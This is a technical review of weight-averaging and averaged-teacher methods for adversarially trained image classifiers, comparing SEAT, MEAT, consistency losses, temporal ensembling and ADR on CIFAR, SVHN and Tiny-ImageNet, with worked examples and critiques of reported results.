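| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | RACC, PGD with 20 steps | RACC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | adversarial training | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
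| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 83.91% | 54.25% | 48.20% |
| ResNet-18 | five TRADES networks, predictions averaged | 83.57% | 53.88% | 49.20% |
| ResNet-18 | SEAT | 83.70% | 56.02% | 51.30% |
| WRN-32-10 | adversarial training | 87.32% | 49.01% | 48.17% |
| WRN-32-10 | TRADES | 85.11% | 54.58% | 52.19% |
| WRN-32-10 | five TRADES networks, predictions averaged | 86.03% | 54.26% | 53.20% |
| WRN-32-10 | SEAT | 86.44% | 59.84% | 55.67% |

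SEAT gains about seven points over adversarial training under AutoAttack and loses less than one point of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the gain is smaller, from 23.91% to 27.87%, and clean accuracy falls from 60.10% to 56.28%.

Some of the AutoAttack scores are inconsistent with other reported results. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands all its component attacks, so the combined score can't exceed the score under any one of them. Yet Wang and Wang report that SEAT on ResNet-18 scores 51.30% under AutoAttack and 50.88% under one component, a targeted version of PGD. The same happens with WRN-32-10 (55.67% against 55.06%) and, by nearly two points, for adversarial training on CIFAR-100. These errors are too small to reverse the ranking, but differences of a point or less between methods mean little.

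The five TRADES networks in the ensemble balanced clean and robust accuracy differently, and each needed its own training run. Wang and Wang also averaged the predictions of networks from four methods. On ResNet-18, this ensemble scored 46.17% under AutoAttack, lower than two of its members scored alone. One of the other two, trained with GAIRAT, had scored 54.76% under PGD but only 31.25% under AutoAttack. SEAT beat both ensembles with a fraction of the computation, but neither ensemble consisted of SEAT's own past students, so the comparison doesn't test the theorem.

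The CutMix augmentation made averaging very effective for Rebuffi and colleagues, but adding it to SEAT lowered the AutoAttack score on ResNet-18 to 49.10% and raised it on WRN-32-10 only to 56.03%. Wang and Wang attribute the drop on ResNet-18 to the small network's limited capacity. They also trained for 120 epochs, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400.

### The late decline and the learning rate

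With the usual staircase schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold at a few fixed epochs, most of SEAT's advantage disappears. Wang and Wang call the result "deteriorated SEAT". On ResNet-18 it scored 45.85% under AutoAttack, only 1.48 points above adversarial training. The problem barely showed under PGD with 20 steps, where the deteriorated model still scored 54.58%. Wang and Wang suggest that networks trained on PGD examples naturally resist PGD with the same loss.

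They trace the failure to the learning rate. At each epoch they compared the network's predictions with those of its recent past versions and recorded the smallest difference. This difference shrank during training and dropped further after each cut in the rate. Once the updates are tiny, the past models are nearly identical, so averaging them has little effect.

Their remedy is to lower the learning rate gradually. For ResNet-18, it stays at 0.01 until epoch 40, falls linearly to 0.001 at epoch 60, then linearly to 0.0001 at epoch 120. SEAT scored 51.30% under AutoAttack with this schedule, 50.48% with a cosine-shaped decline, and 51.44% with a rate that rises and falls in cycles. A learning-rate warm-up, which changes only the start of training, left SEAT at 45.82%.

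These results show that the schedule matters, but homogenisation only partly explains why. An average of nearly identical models should perform about as well as any one of them, so homogenisation can explain why averaging stops helping, but not why robust accuracy falls. For the average to get worse, the models in it must get worse, and that is robust overfitting, the cause that Rebuffi and colleagues had proposed. Wang and Wang's formal result adds little, because it shows only that the learning rate appears in the formula for the gap between averaged weights and averaged predictions. It does not show that a gentler schedule makes the network more robust.

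The schedule also complicates the main comparison. On ResNet-18, SEAT gains 1.48 points over adversarial training with the staircase schedule and another 5.45 with the linear schedule, for a total of 6.93. On WRN-32-10, the corresponding gains are 1.79 and 5.71 points. The gains with the staircase schedule are close to the 1.51 points that Gowal and colleagues measured for averaging alone. Some of the additional gain with the linear schedule may come from its effect on the student itself. Wang and Wang plot the student's accuracy under PGD for each schedule, but their tables give no AutoAttack score for a student trained with the linear one.

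One of Wang and Wang's own tests supports the same conclusion. They varied the warm-up constant c from 0 to 10,000 and found that large values made the network slightly less robust. By the formula above, the average covers about the last 1 + t/c updates during the warm-up. With c = 10,000 and batches of 128 images, that is fewer than six updates even at the end of a 120-epoch run, so the average is practically the student. If such a network is only slightly less robust than SEAT, averaging can't be responsible for most of the gain. This reading is uncertain, because they also equate c = 10,000 with epoch 32, as though c postponed the start of averaging.

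The adversarial training baseline also looks weak. It scored 48.29% under 20-step PGD, whereas the 18-layer baseline of Hwang and colleagues reached 53.01% under ten steps at its best checkpoint.

### Replacing the mean with a median

The linear schedule only postpones the decline. When Hu and colleagues tested SEAT on a 34-layer wide network, its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 59.25% at the best checkpoint to 51.95% at the last.

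Hu and colleagues think robust overfitting pushes some individual weights to abnormally large or small values. An average dilutes these values but can't discard them, and an exponential average gives the largest shares to the newest checkpoints, which have overfitted most. They take their remedy from image processing, where a median filter removes isolated extreme pixels that an averaging filter only blurs.

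Suppose that one weight has these values at five successive checkpoints:

0.20, 0.21, 0.19, 0.20, 0.90

The mean is 0.34, which is higher than four of the five values. An exponential average with a decay of 0.5, in which the last value counts for half, is 0.55. That decay is unrealistically low but convenient for five numbers. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 0.20. If the last value were 9.0 instead of 0.90, the mean would rise to 1.96 and the median would stay at 0.20.

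The median resists outliers only while they are a minority. If overfitting had affected three of the five checkpoints, giving 0.20, 0.21, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the median would be 0.85, further from the original value than the mean of 0.62. The median also has no advantage over the mean when values drift steadily, as in 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where both are 3.

MEAT applies this operation to every weight separately. It starts at epoch 60 of 120, when overfitting sets in, and takes the median over the growing set of checkpoints since then. A final pass over the data recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics. The resulting network can combine values from many different checkpoints. The approximation argument for averaged weights does not apply to this network, because deviations from a median need not sum to zero (in the first example they sum to 0.70).

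To support their diagnosis, Hu and colleagues plot the weights in the last convolutional layer and find them more tightly clustered with MEAT. This confirms that the median removes extreme values, but it doesn't show that those values caused the loss of robustness.

### Best and last checkpoints

Hu and colleagues report the accuracy of the best checkpoint and, in parentheses, of the last, all with the 34-layer network and a limit of 8/255:

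| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD with 20 steps | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD with 20 steps | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 48.93% (44.42%) | 45.62% (41.99%) | 26.84% (20.25%) | 22.48% (16.98%) |
| the same with weight averaging | 57.78% (54.93%) | 52.79% (49.88%) | 32.41% (29.84%) | 28.83% (25.19%) |
| SEAT | 59.25% (51.95%) | 54.82% (47.95%) | 34.17% (26.62%) | 29.70% (22.08%) |
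| MEAT | 60.08% (58.89%) | 55.20% (54.26%) | 35.03% (33.11%) | 30.64% (27.42%) |

They state that MEAT improves the best and last robustness of adversarial training "by 8.19% and 12.86%". These figures are percentage-point gains in accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100, from 26.84% to 35.03% at the best checkpoint and from 20.25% to 33.11% at the last. In relative terms, the gains are 31% and 64%. Under AutoAttack, the gains on CIFAR-100 are 8.16 and 10.44 points.

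MEAT's main advantage over SEAT is at the end of training, where it leads by 6.31 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Early stopping gives almost the same result with either method, since their best checkpoints differ by only 0.38 points.

The comparison with SEAT can't isolate the effect of the median, because MEAT also differs from SEAT in giving all its checkpoints equal influence. Plain weight averaging is a better control. MEAT beats it by 2.41 points at the best checkpoint and 4.38 at the last, but this comparison isolates the median only if the plain average weights all checkpoints equally. Hu and colleagues say it does when they discuss the results, and use this to explain why SEAT falls by 7.30 points under PGD and the plain average by 2.85. However, when they introduce weight averaging, they define it with the exponential rule and a fixed decay.

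On CIFAR-100, the median does less to prevent the decline in robustness. MEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack falls 3.22 points between its best and last checkpoints, compared with 3.64 for the plain average. If isolated extreme weights were the main cause of robust overfitting, the median should have removed more of the drop. A shift in most of the late checkpoints would better explain this result.

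With better augmentation, the choice between mean and median can matter very little. With the IDBH augmentation scheme, plain averaging scored 55.72% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at its best checkpoint and 55.70% at its last, which is better than MEAT without IDBH. Using the median with IDBH raised these scores only to 56.13% and 55.89%. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, so gains of this size may be noise.

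Hu and colleagues also added MEAT to other forms of adversarial training. With TRADES, the drop in accuracy under PGD between the best and last checkpoints shrank from 2.29 points to 0.13. With MART, which puts more emphasis on misclassified images, it shrank less, from 4.46 to 2.97. Both baselines used no averaging, so a mean instead of a median might have achieved part of the improvement.

### Storage and time

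A running mean needs one extra set of weights, which each new checkpoint updates in place. Izmailov and colleagues put the additional memory at around 10% even for large networks, because intermediate results take up most of the memory during training. A median can't be updated this way, because the old median and a new value don't determine the new median, so an exact calculation needs all the earlier values.

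Hu and colleagues describe MEAT's additional computation as negligible but give no figures for time or storage. Their 34-layer network has about 46 million weights, or roughly 185 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Saving one checkpoint per epoch from epoch 60 to epoch 120 would take about 11 gigabytes, which fits easily on a disk. Saving one after every update, as often as SEAT can update its running average, would take over four terabytes. Calculating the median weights once at the end of training means taking 46 million medians of about 60 numbers each, which is little work compared with a day of adversarial training. To look for the best checkpoint, the defender has to repeat both this calculation and the pass for batch normalisation at every epoch tested.

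Using fewer checkpoints would reduce storage. In *SeWA*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a mechanism to select which late checkpoints to average, and report that a few are enough in non-adversarial training. But if a median were taken over only a few checkpoints, fewer overfitted ones would be needed to form a majority.

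## Training the student to agree with its own average

Zhang and colleagues adapted Mean Teacher to adversarial training in 2022 by adding a consistency loss to the student's training. The student classifies an adversarial example, the averaged teacher classifies the clean original, and the loss penalises the difference between the two predictions. The defender keeps the teacher after training. SEAT and MEAT don't use the average in the training loss, so the student learns exactly as it would without one.

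Zhang and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without an averaged teacher, penalising differences between the model's own predictions on clean and adversarial versions of each image. For the first 100 epochs, robust accuracy was similar on training and test images, with or without the penalty. After the first cut in the learning rate, the gap widened, but much less with the penalty. Squared error worked better than Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, but it lowered clean accuracy the most. They introduced the averaged teacher to avoid this loss.

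### The objective and the algorithm

The full objective is

minimise over θₛ the sum over all images of [ maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of { L(f(x′; θₛ), y) + λ · ‖f(x′; θₛ) − f(x; θₜ)‖² } ]

Here θₛ and θₜ are the weights of the student and the teacher, f gives the class probabilities, x is the clean image with label y, and x′ is its adversarial version. The consistency weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The teacher's weights follow the usual EMA rule.

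Training lasts 200 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that falls tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Until epoch 100, the student goes through ordinary adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues copy its weights to the teacher after every update. They consider the student's early predictions too inaccurate to be useful targets. From epoch 100 onwards, each batch of 128 images goes through four steps:

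1. The teacher classifies the clean images.
2. PGD takes ten steps to find changes that raise the whole loss, including the disagreement with the teacher.
3. One update changes the student's weights to lower the same loss on the altered images.
4. The teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the student's, since the decay is 0.999.

The teacher adds little computation, because it needs only one forward pass per batch, while PGD with ten steps needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the student. The average includes no weights from the start of training, since it begins as a copy of the student at epoch 100. One epoch later, after about 390 updates, that copy makes up 68% of the teacher. The first targets after the cut therefore come mostly from weights that robust overfitting has not yet affected.

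The consistency weight rises gradually to 30 (10 for a larger network) along a Gaussian curve. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) had used the same kind of ramp-up and found that a slow rise was very important. Without it, the network easily got stuck in a solution that did not classify the images meaningfully.

The ramp-up mattered less in adversarial training. Applying the full penalty from epoch 100 gave 81.75% clean accuracy and 50.55% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.56% and 50.75% with the ramp-up. Starting the ramp-up at epoch 1 gave worse results, 79.46% and 49.63%.

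### One image through the loss

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for a clean picture of a cat. The table shows the loss for three possible student predictions on the adversarial version of the picture, with λ = 30.

| Student's probabilities (cat, dog, ship) | Loss from the label | Loss from the teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
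| 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.92 | 5.40 | 6.32 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.13 | 4.15 |

In the first row, the attack has succeeded and the student's top class is "dog". The label loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. The squared differences for "cat" and "dog" are 0.30² each, which add up to 0.18, or 5.40 when multiplied by 30. Both parts of the loss push the student back towards "cat".

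They conflict in the last row. Ordinary adversarial training would reward the student for being 98% certain, but the teacher's target makes the total loss nearly as high as when the student is fooled. The total is lowest when the student gives the cat a probability of about 0.72, slightly above the teacher's. The teacher limits how confident the student can become on any one image before its loss starts to rise. This limit can change during training, because the teacher slowly follows the student.

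Suppose the teacher misclassifies the clean image of a cat, giving probabilities of 0.30 for the cat, 0.65 for the dog and 0.05 for the third class. The student's best prediction on the adversarial example is then about 0.33 for the cat and 0.63 for the dog, so it minimises its loss by answering "dog" even though the image is labelled "cat". This is the confirmation bias that Tarvainen and Valpola warned about. The pull toward the teacher's prediction also prevents the student from memorising difficult images one by one, which may help late in adversarial training.

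### Results on three datasets

Zhang and colleagues added the averaged teacher to ordinary adversarial training and to TRADES. The table shows percentage accuracy at the best checkpoint, without and with the teacher. C&W is PGD with the loss from an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. The gap is robust accuracy on training images minus that on test images, in percentage points, under ten-step PGD at the last checkpoint. The larger network is a 28-layer wide residual network (WRN-28-10).

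| Data and network | Base method | Clean accuracy | RACC, PGD with 10 steps | RACC, C&W | RACC, AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | adversarial training | 83.62 → 83.56 | 52.25 → 56.25 | 49.47 → 52.30 | 46.96 → 50.75 | 42.05 → 17.41 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.69 → 82.36 | 53.87 → 55.44 | 50.69 → 52.19 | 49.57 → 51.16 | 26.17 → 15.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | adversarial training | 56.96 → 58.17 | 28.78 → 30.22 | 26.75 → 27.97 | 24.13 → 26.03 | 69.05 → 36.11 |
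| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 57.14 → 58.20 | 29.88 → 30.69 | 25.29 → 26.59 | 24.20 → 25.72 | 52.30 → 32.86 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | adversarial training | 88.96 → 91.67 | 54.36 → 60.61 | 48.11 → 53.93 | 46.41 → 50.71 | 48.59 → 26.53 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 90.56 → 90.48 | 62.52 → 61.94 | 56.61 → 54.90 | 43.20 → 50.68 | 30.02 → 23.37 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | adversarial training | 86.84 → 84.52 | 55.62 → 58.38 | 54.16 → 56.19 | 51.56 → 53.46 | 50.82 → 21.16 |
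| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 83.96 → 85.28 | 56.46 → 58.93 | 53.24 → 56.28 | 52.14 → 55.03 | 43.99 → 18.06 |

AutoAttack accuracy improved in all eight comparisons, by 1.52 to 7.48 points. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training gained 3.79 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, the larger network lost 2.32 points of clean accuracy with ordinary adversarial training.

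With TRADES on SVHN, the teacher lowered robust accuracy by 0.58 points under PGD and 1.71 under C&W, but raised it by 7.48 under AutoAttack. Without the teacher, TRADES had an unusually large gap between its scores, with 56.61% under C&W and only 43.20% under AutoAttack, so the weaker attacks greatly overstated its robustness. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern for TRADES on SVHN, with 52.76% under C&W and 40.36% under AutoAttack. The declines under PGD and C&W are therefore weak evidence against the teacher.

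The gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 42.05 to 17.41 points, but more than half of that reduction seems to have come from a poorer fit to the training images rather than better accuracy on test images. This estimate assumes that the baseline of Zhang and colleagues ended with about the same robust accuracy on test images as Dong and colleagues got when they trained the same baseline on the same schedule, which was 44.92%. Its robust accuracy on training images would then have been about 87%. With the teacher, robust accuracy on training images was at most 74%, because robust accuracy on test images never exceeded 56.25%.

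A smaller gap doesn't guarantee a more robust network either. When Zhang and colleagues started the consistency loss at epoch 1, the gap fell further, to 13.23 points, but robust and clean accuracy were both lower than with the later start.

### How much of the effect comes from averaging

To see what the average contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained a student with the consistency loss but without an average and compared it with the averaged teacher. The teacher was clearly more robust soon after the first learning-rate cut, but the student improved gradually and ended at about the same robust accuracy. The gap was almost the same for both, and far smaller than in plain adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the consistency loss is mainly responsible for reducing overfitting, and that the average slightly improves robust accuracy.

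They show this result only as curves, but their comparison with earlier methods supports it with numbers. All of these methods build on ordinary adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | RACC, AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training alone | 83.62% | 46.96% | 42.05 |
| distillation and weight averaging (Chen and colleagues) | 83.63% | 49.22% | 20.77 |
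| consistency between two augmentations | 84.73% | 49.16% | 17.64 |
| temporal ensembling | 82.56% | 50.30% | 18.76 |
| averaged teacher | 83.56% | 50.75% | 17.41 |

The method in the third row, by Tack and colleagues, makes adversarial examples from two differently augmented copies of an image and penalises differences between the model's predictions on them. It does not average weights or past predictions, yet its gap is within a quarter of a point of the averaged teacher's. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 1.59 points lower, so the averaged teacher may still have better robust accuracy.

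These results are evidence against the claim that averaging by itself prevents robust overfitting, and so is the late decline of averaged networks in the experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. The combined method of Chen and colleagues does reduce the gap substantially, but it includes distillation from fixed teachers, which is also a consistency loss.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, suggest why the loss should matter more. They describe adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the training algorithm, in which cutting the learning rate gives the training algorithm an advantage. Smaller updates let it memorise details of individual adversarial examples that don't help on test images. Robust overfitting didn't appear when they never cut the learning rate. They also collected adversarial examples that a network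 had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Those checkpoints classified most of the examples correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it hadn't.

Averaging the student's weights does not stop this memorisation unless the average also affects the student's training. Wang and colleagues propose training the student towards the averaged model's predictions. They also tried a smaller cut in the learning rate and a stronger attack during training. Each of the three methods greatly reduced robust overfitting, but the last two need no teacher.

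The ablation by Zhang and colleagues compares an averaged network with one that was never averaged, so it remains uncertain whether the average helped by supplying better targets, by being a better final model, or both. To separate the two effects, they would also have needed to test the student that learned from the averaged teacher, or average the weights of the student that learned without one. Tarvainen and Valpola avoided this problem in their comparison and found that averaged targets brought no benefit once all labels were available.

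Another test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that averaging does affect overfitting somewhat. They compared decays of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999, and the gap shrank as the decay rose. At 0.90 the average covers only about ten updates, so the teacher is almost the same as the current student. They again show the result only as curves, so the effect may be small.

In single-step adversarial training, a consistency loss can keep the average robust, and the average can then restore a student that collapses. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that in plain single-step training the average eventually drifts with the student, so resetting the student to the average fails. When two loss terms penalise differences between clean and adversarial outputs, the average stays robust. The student still collapses in half of the runs on CIFAR-10, but resetting it to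 the average rescues the training. Sudden collapse is a different problem from robust overfitting, so this doesn't settle whether the same holds for training with ten-step PGD.

### Averaging predictions instead of weights

Dong and colleagues applied temporal ensembling, the closest competitor in the table, to adversarial training a year before the averaged teacher was used there. They thought robust overfitting came from memorising labels that are too certain. A label gives the correct class a probability of 1, even if the image is so close to another class that a small change makes it ambiguous. They trained two networks separately and found that mostly the same images had high adversarial loss in both, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to lie more in the images than in the particular network. Overfitting also disappeared when they set a small limit on the size of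 the perturbations, as their explanation predicts.

After each epoch, their method updates the stored average pᵢ for training image i with a decay of 0.9:

pᵢ ← 0.9 · pᵢ + 0.1 · f(xᵢ; θₛ)

The method scales pᵢ so that its entries add up to 1, then uses it as the target for the student's prediction on the adversarial example. The penalty is again a squared difference with a weight of 30 and a ramp-up, and it becomes active near the first learning-rate cut, as *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) notes. The two methods thus have almost the same loss but get the target from different places. The stored predictions, with a decay of 0.9 per epoch, average over about ten epochs, while the averaged teacher, with a decay of 0.999 per update, covers about two and a half.

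Temporal ensembling kept robust accuracy nearly steady without averaging weights. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the baseline's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.74% at the best checkpoint to 41.84% at the last, while with temporal ensembling it fell only from 50.59% to 49.62%. Dong and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain by the same amount. Accuracy still fell by 4.63 points between the best and last checkpoints, so targets that differ from image to image seem to matter.

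Zhang and colleagues report 50.75% for the averaged teacher and 50.30% for temporal ensembling, which is too close to establish a winner. Dong and colleagues measured 50.37% for their method over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Results for the same method vary even more between papers. For example, the combination by Chen and colleagues scores 49.22% in Zhang and colleagues' table and 50.42% in Dong and colleagues'. Under C&W, temporal ensembling is slightly ahead, at 52.50% against 52.30%. With TRADES, the averaged teacher has a clearer lead under AutoAttack, at 51.16% against 48.97%, but its clean accuracy is 1.52 points lower.

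Temporal ensembling stores one number per class for every training image. At four bytes per number, that takes two megabytes for CIFAR-10's 500,000 numbers and would take about five gigabytes for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Laine and Aila suggest keeping such a large table in a file, since training rarely reads each entry. An averaged teacher instead needs a second copy of the network's weights, which takes about 45 megabytes for ResNet-18 regardless of the number of images.

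The stored predictions give no target for a new image. They also combine the model's outputs for differently cropped and flipped versions of the same picture, whereas an averaged teacher can classify the exact version used to make the student's adversarial example. In Laine and Aila's experiments without adversarial training, using the same flip for both predictions improved accuracy by about half a percentage point.

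The averaged teacher can also classify new adversarial examples and images with a trigger, so it can serve as the final model. A defender who uses temporal ensembling has to deploy the student.

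## Soft labels from an averaged teacher, and what makes a teacher useful

A consistency loss keeps the dataset's label and adds the teacher's prediction as another target. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) instead used the averaged teacher to rewrite the label. Their method, ADR, replaces a label such as "cat" with a probability for each class, and uses these probabilities both to generate the adversarial example and to update the student.

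### How confident robust networks are

Wu and colleagues first compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 if a prediction gives one class all the probability and about 2.30 if it spreads the probability equally over ten classes. The ordinary network was usually confident, even about images from CIFAR-100, most of which show classes that it had never seen. The robust network was much less sure about those images, and also about the CIFAR-10 images that it misclassified. Its predictions barely changed under ten-step PGD, with an average shift of 0.11 against 5.95 for the ordinary network. (The measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 1 in its usual form, so the scale of these two figures is unclear.)

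They conclude that robust networks are better calibrated. When a calibrated network gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. The entropy comparison shows that the robust network is less sure when it is wrong, which is weaker evidence of calibration than measuring it directly. They argue that labels should be softer because a label with all its probability on one class trains the student to be more confident than robust networks normally are.

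### Building the label

The teacher in ADR is a moving average of the student. It starts as a copy of the student's initial weights and uses a decay of 0.995, so with batches of 128 images its memory is about half an epoch. For each clean image, the method computes

P = softmax(teacher's scores / τ)

λᵢ = λ − ( P(predicted class) − P(correct class) ), but never below 0

label = λᵢ · P + (1 − λᵢ) · y

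Here y is the original label, with probability 1 for the correct class. Dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature τ above 1 flattens its probabilities. The mixing factor λ sets how much of the new label comes from the teacher. PGD then uses this label to generate adversarial examples against the student, and the student trains on them.

Zhang and colleagues waited until epoch 100 before using their teacher's predictions. ADR uses them from the first update but gives them less weight early in training. On CIFAR-10, λ, which sets the teacher's share of the label, rises from 0.7 to 0.95. The temperature τ falls from 2.5 to 2, so the teacher's probabilities are flatter early on. Both change along a cosine curve over 200 epochs.

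Suppose the teacher scores a picture of a cat as 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. At the end of training, τ = 2, and dividing the scores by it gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The teacher is correct, so λᵢ stays at 0.95, and the label for cat is 0.95 · 0.665 + 0.05 = 0.68.

Now suppose the teacher swaps the scores for cat and dog. Its prediction is wrong by a margin of 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42, which lowers λᵢ to 0.53. The cat's share of the label is then 0.53 · 0.245 + 0.47 = 0.60.

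| Case | λᵢ | Teacher's probabilities (cat, dog, ship) | Label (cat, dog, ship) |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher correct, start of training | 0.70 | 0.61, 0.27, 0.12 | 0.72, 0.19, 0.09 |
| teacher correct, end of training | 0.95 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.68, 0.23, 0.09 |
| teacher wrong, end of training | 0.53 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 |

Without the correction, the last label would have been 0.28 for cat and 0.63 for dog, and the student would have learned the teacher's mistake. The correction always prevents this. If the teacher is wrong by a margin g, the correct class stays on top as long as λᵢ(1 + g) is below 1. The correction sets λᵢ to λ − g, and (λ − g)(1 + g) can never exceed λ, which is below 1. If g is greater than λ, the method ignores the teacher and uses the original label. However, the "correct" class is whichever one the dataset gives, so on a poisoned image the same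 rule would keep the attacker's target label on top.

The labels can become much softer than this example suggests, because the teacher is an average of students that were themselves trained on softened labels, and the method then softens the teacher's predictions again. With ten classes, if the student reproduces its label exactly and the nine wrong classes share the remainder equally, the label at the final settings settles at about 18% for the correct class and 9% for each of the others. Wu and colleagues' histograms are consistent with this calculation. The trained network's entropies lie between roughly 2.17 and 2.30, so its top class rarely gets as much as 30%.

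ADR's network is right about 82% of the time on clean images but never more than 30% sure, so it is badly underconfident and not well calibrated in the usual sense. This doesn't directly affect robust accuracy, which depends only on which class ranks first. Very flat outputs could weaken an attack's gradients, though AutoAttack is designed to handle this. Wu and colleagues also found that running PGD for more than 16 steps did not lower accuracy further, and that large enough perturbations reduced it to zero.

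### What the labels and the average each contribute

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues left open whether the average helps as a source of targets or as the final model, and this method's results help answer that question. Wu and colleagues tested both the student that learned from the new labels and its averaged teacher. They also averaged the weights of a student trained on ordinary labels. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and WRN-34-10 is a 34-layer wide network.

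| Data and network | Adversarial training | Average as final model | ADR labels, student tested | ADR labels, average tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.38% | 50.85% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 26.87% | 27.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.46% | 20.23% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.12% | 53.97% | 53.25% | 54.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 28.45% | 30.22% | 29.35% | 30.46% |
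| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | 20.76% | 22.77% | 21.85% | 23.01% |

Both uses of the average help, but their gains overlap. On ResNet-18, the labels alone gain slightly more than the averaged final model alone, and adding the labels to the averaged model gains about one more point. On the larger network, the averaged final model gains more by itself, and the labels add only 0.13 to 0.24 points. Wu and colleagues reused the ResNet-18 values of λ and τ for the larger network to save on tuning, so the labels might do better with other settings. At the settings they used, a defender with a large network could get nearly all the benefit by averaging the weights from an ordinary adversarial training run.

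Part of the gain from soft labels does not depend on the teacher. Wu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary label smoothing, and its best robust accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 48.8% without smoothing and 50.4% with ADR. Labels that reflect which classes a particular image resembles therefore seem to add about 0.6 points over ordinary smoothing. None of the comparisons replaces the averaged teacher with the current student, so it is unclear how much of that 0.6 depends on averaging.

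The labels reduce robust overfitting but don't eliminate it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 3.20 points between the best and last checkpoints with ADR and by 5.62 without it. But when ADR was added to TRADES on CIFAR-100, the drop grew from 0.93 to 1.27 points, though accuracy was higher at both checkpoints. Over five runs, ADR raised accuracy under 100-step PGD by an average of 2.31 points, with standard deviations below 0.2. On ResNet-18, it increased the time per epoch from 81 to 83 seconds.

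ADR's best results also use adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. With it, a ResNet-18 reached 28.50% on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues compare that figure with 26.03% for the method of Zhang and colleagues, which doesn't use weight perturbation. Without weight perturbation, the averaged ADR network scored 27.51% on CIFAR-100 and 50.85% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues had reported 50.75% on CIFAR-10.

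### Two teachers from the same training run

Distillation from a robust teacher sometimes makes the student less robust. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, isolated one cause by comparing two teachers from a single training run. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and kept two checkpoints, the one with the best robust accuracy, usually from epochs 100 to 120, and the overfitted last one. They then trained a new ResNet-18 with each as its teacher. The best checkpoint suppressed robust overfitting in its student, and the last one made it worse. The teachers shared an architecture, data and training method, so only the extra epochs could explain the difference.

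Lee and Chung trace the effect to one group of training images. They trained 60 networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its best checkpoint. With ResNet-18, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable, although which images qualify depends on the network and the attack. There were 1,559 for a 34-layer wide network, and 38 for ResNet-18 when they reduced the perturbation limit to 2/255.

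A student that can't classify such an image by any robust feature can still memorise accidental details. Lee and Chung tested this by shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them in training, and its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell almost exactly as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious damage. So the network seems to gain nothing useful from the unlearnable images, and fitting them causes the overfitting.

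The teacher determines how hard the student tries to fit them. For two classes, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score for the correct class is

student's probability − teacher's probability

If the teacher and student are both at 0.5 on an unlearnable image, the derivative is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If the teacher is at 0.99 while the student is still at 0.5, the derivative is −0.49, almost the −0.5 that a hard label would give. It stays large until the student also becomes confident, which it can only do by memorising the image.

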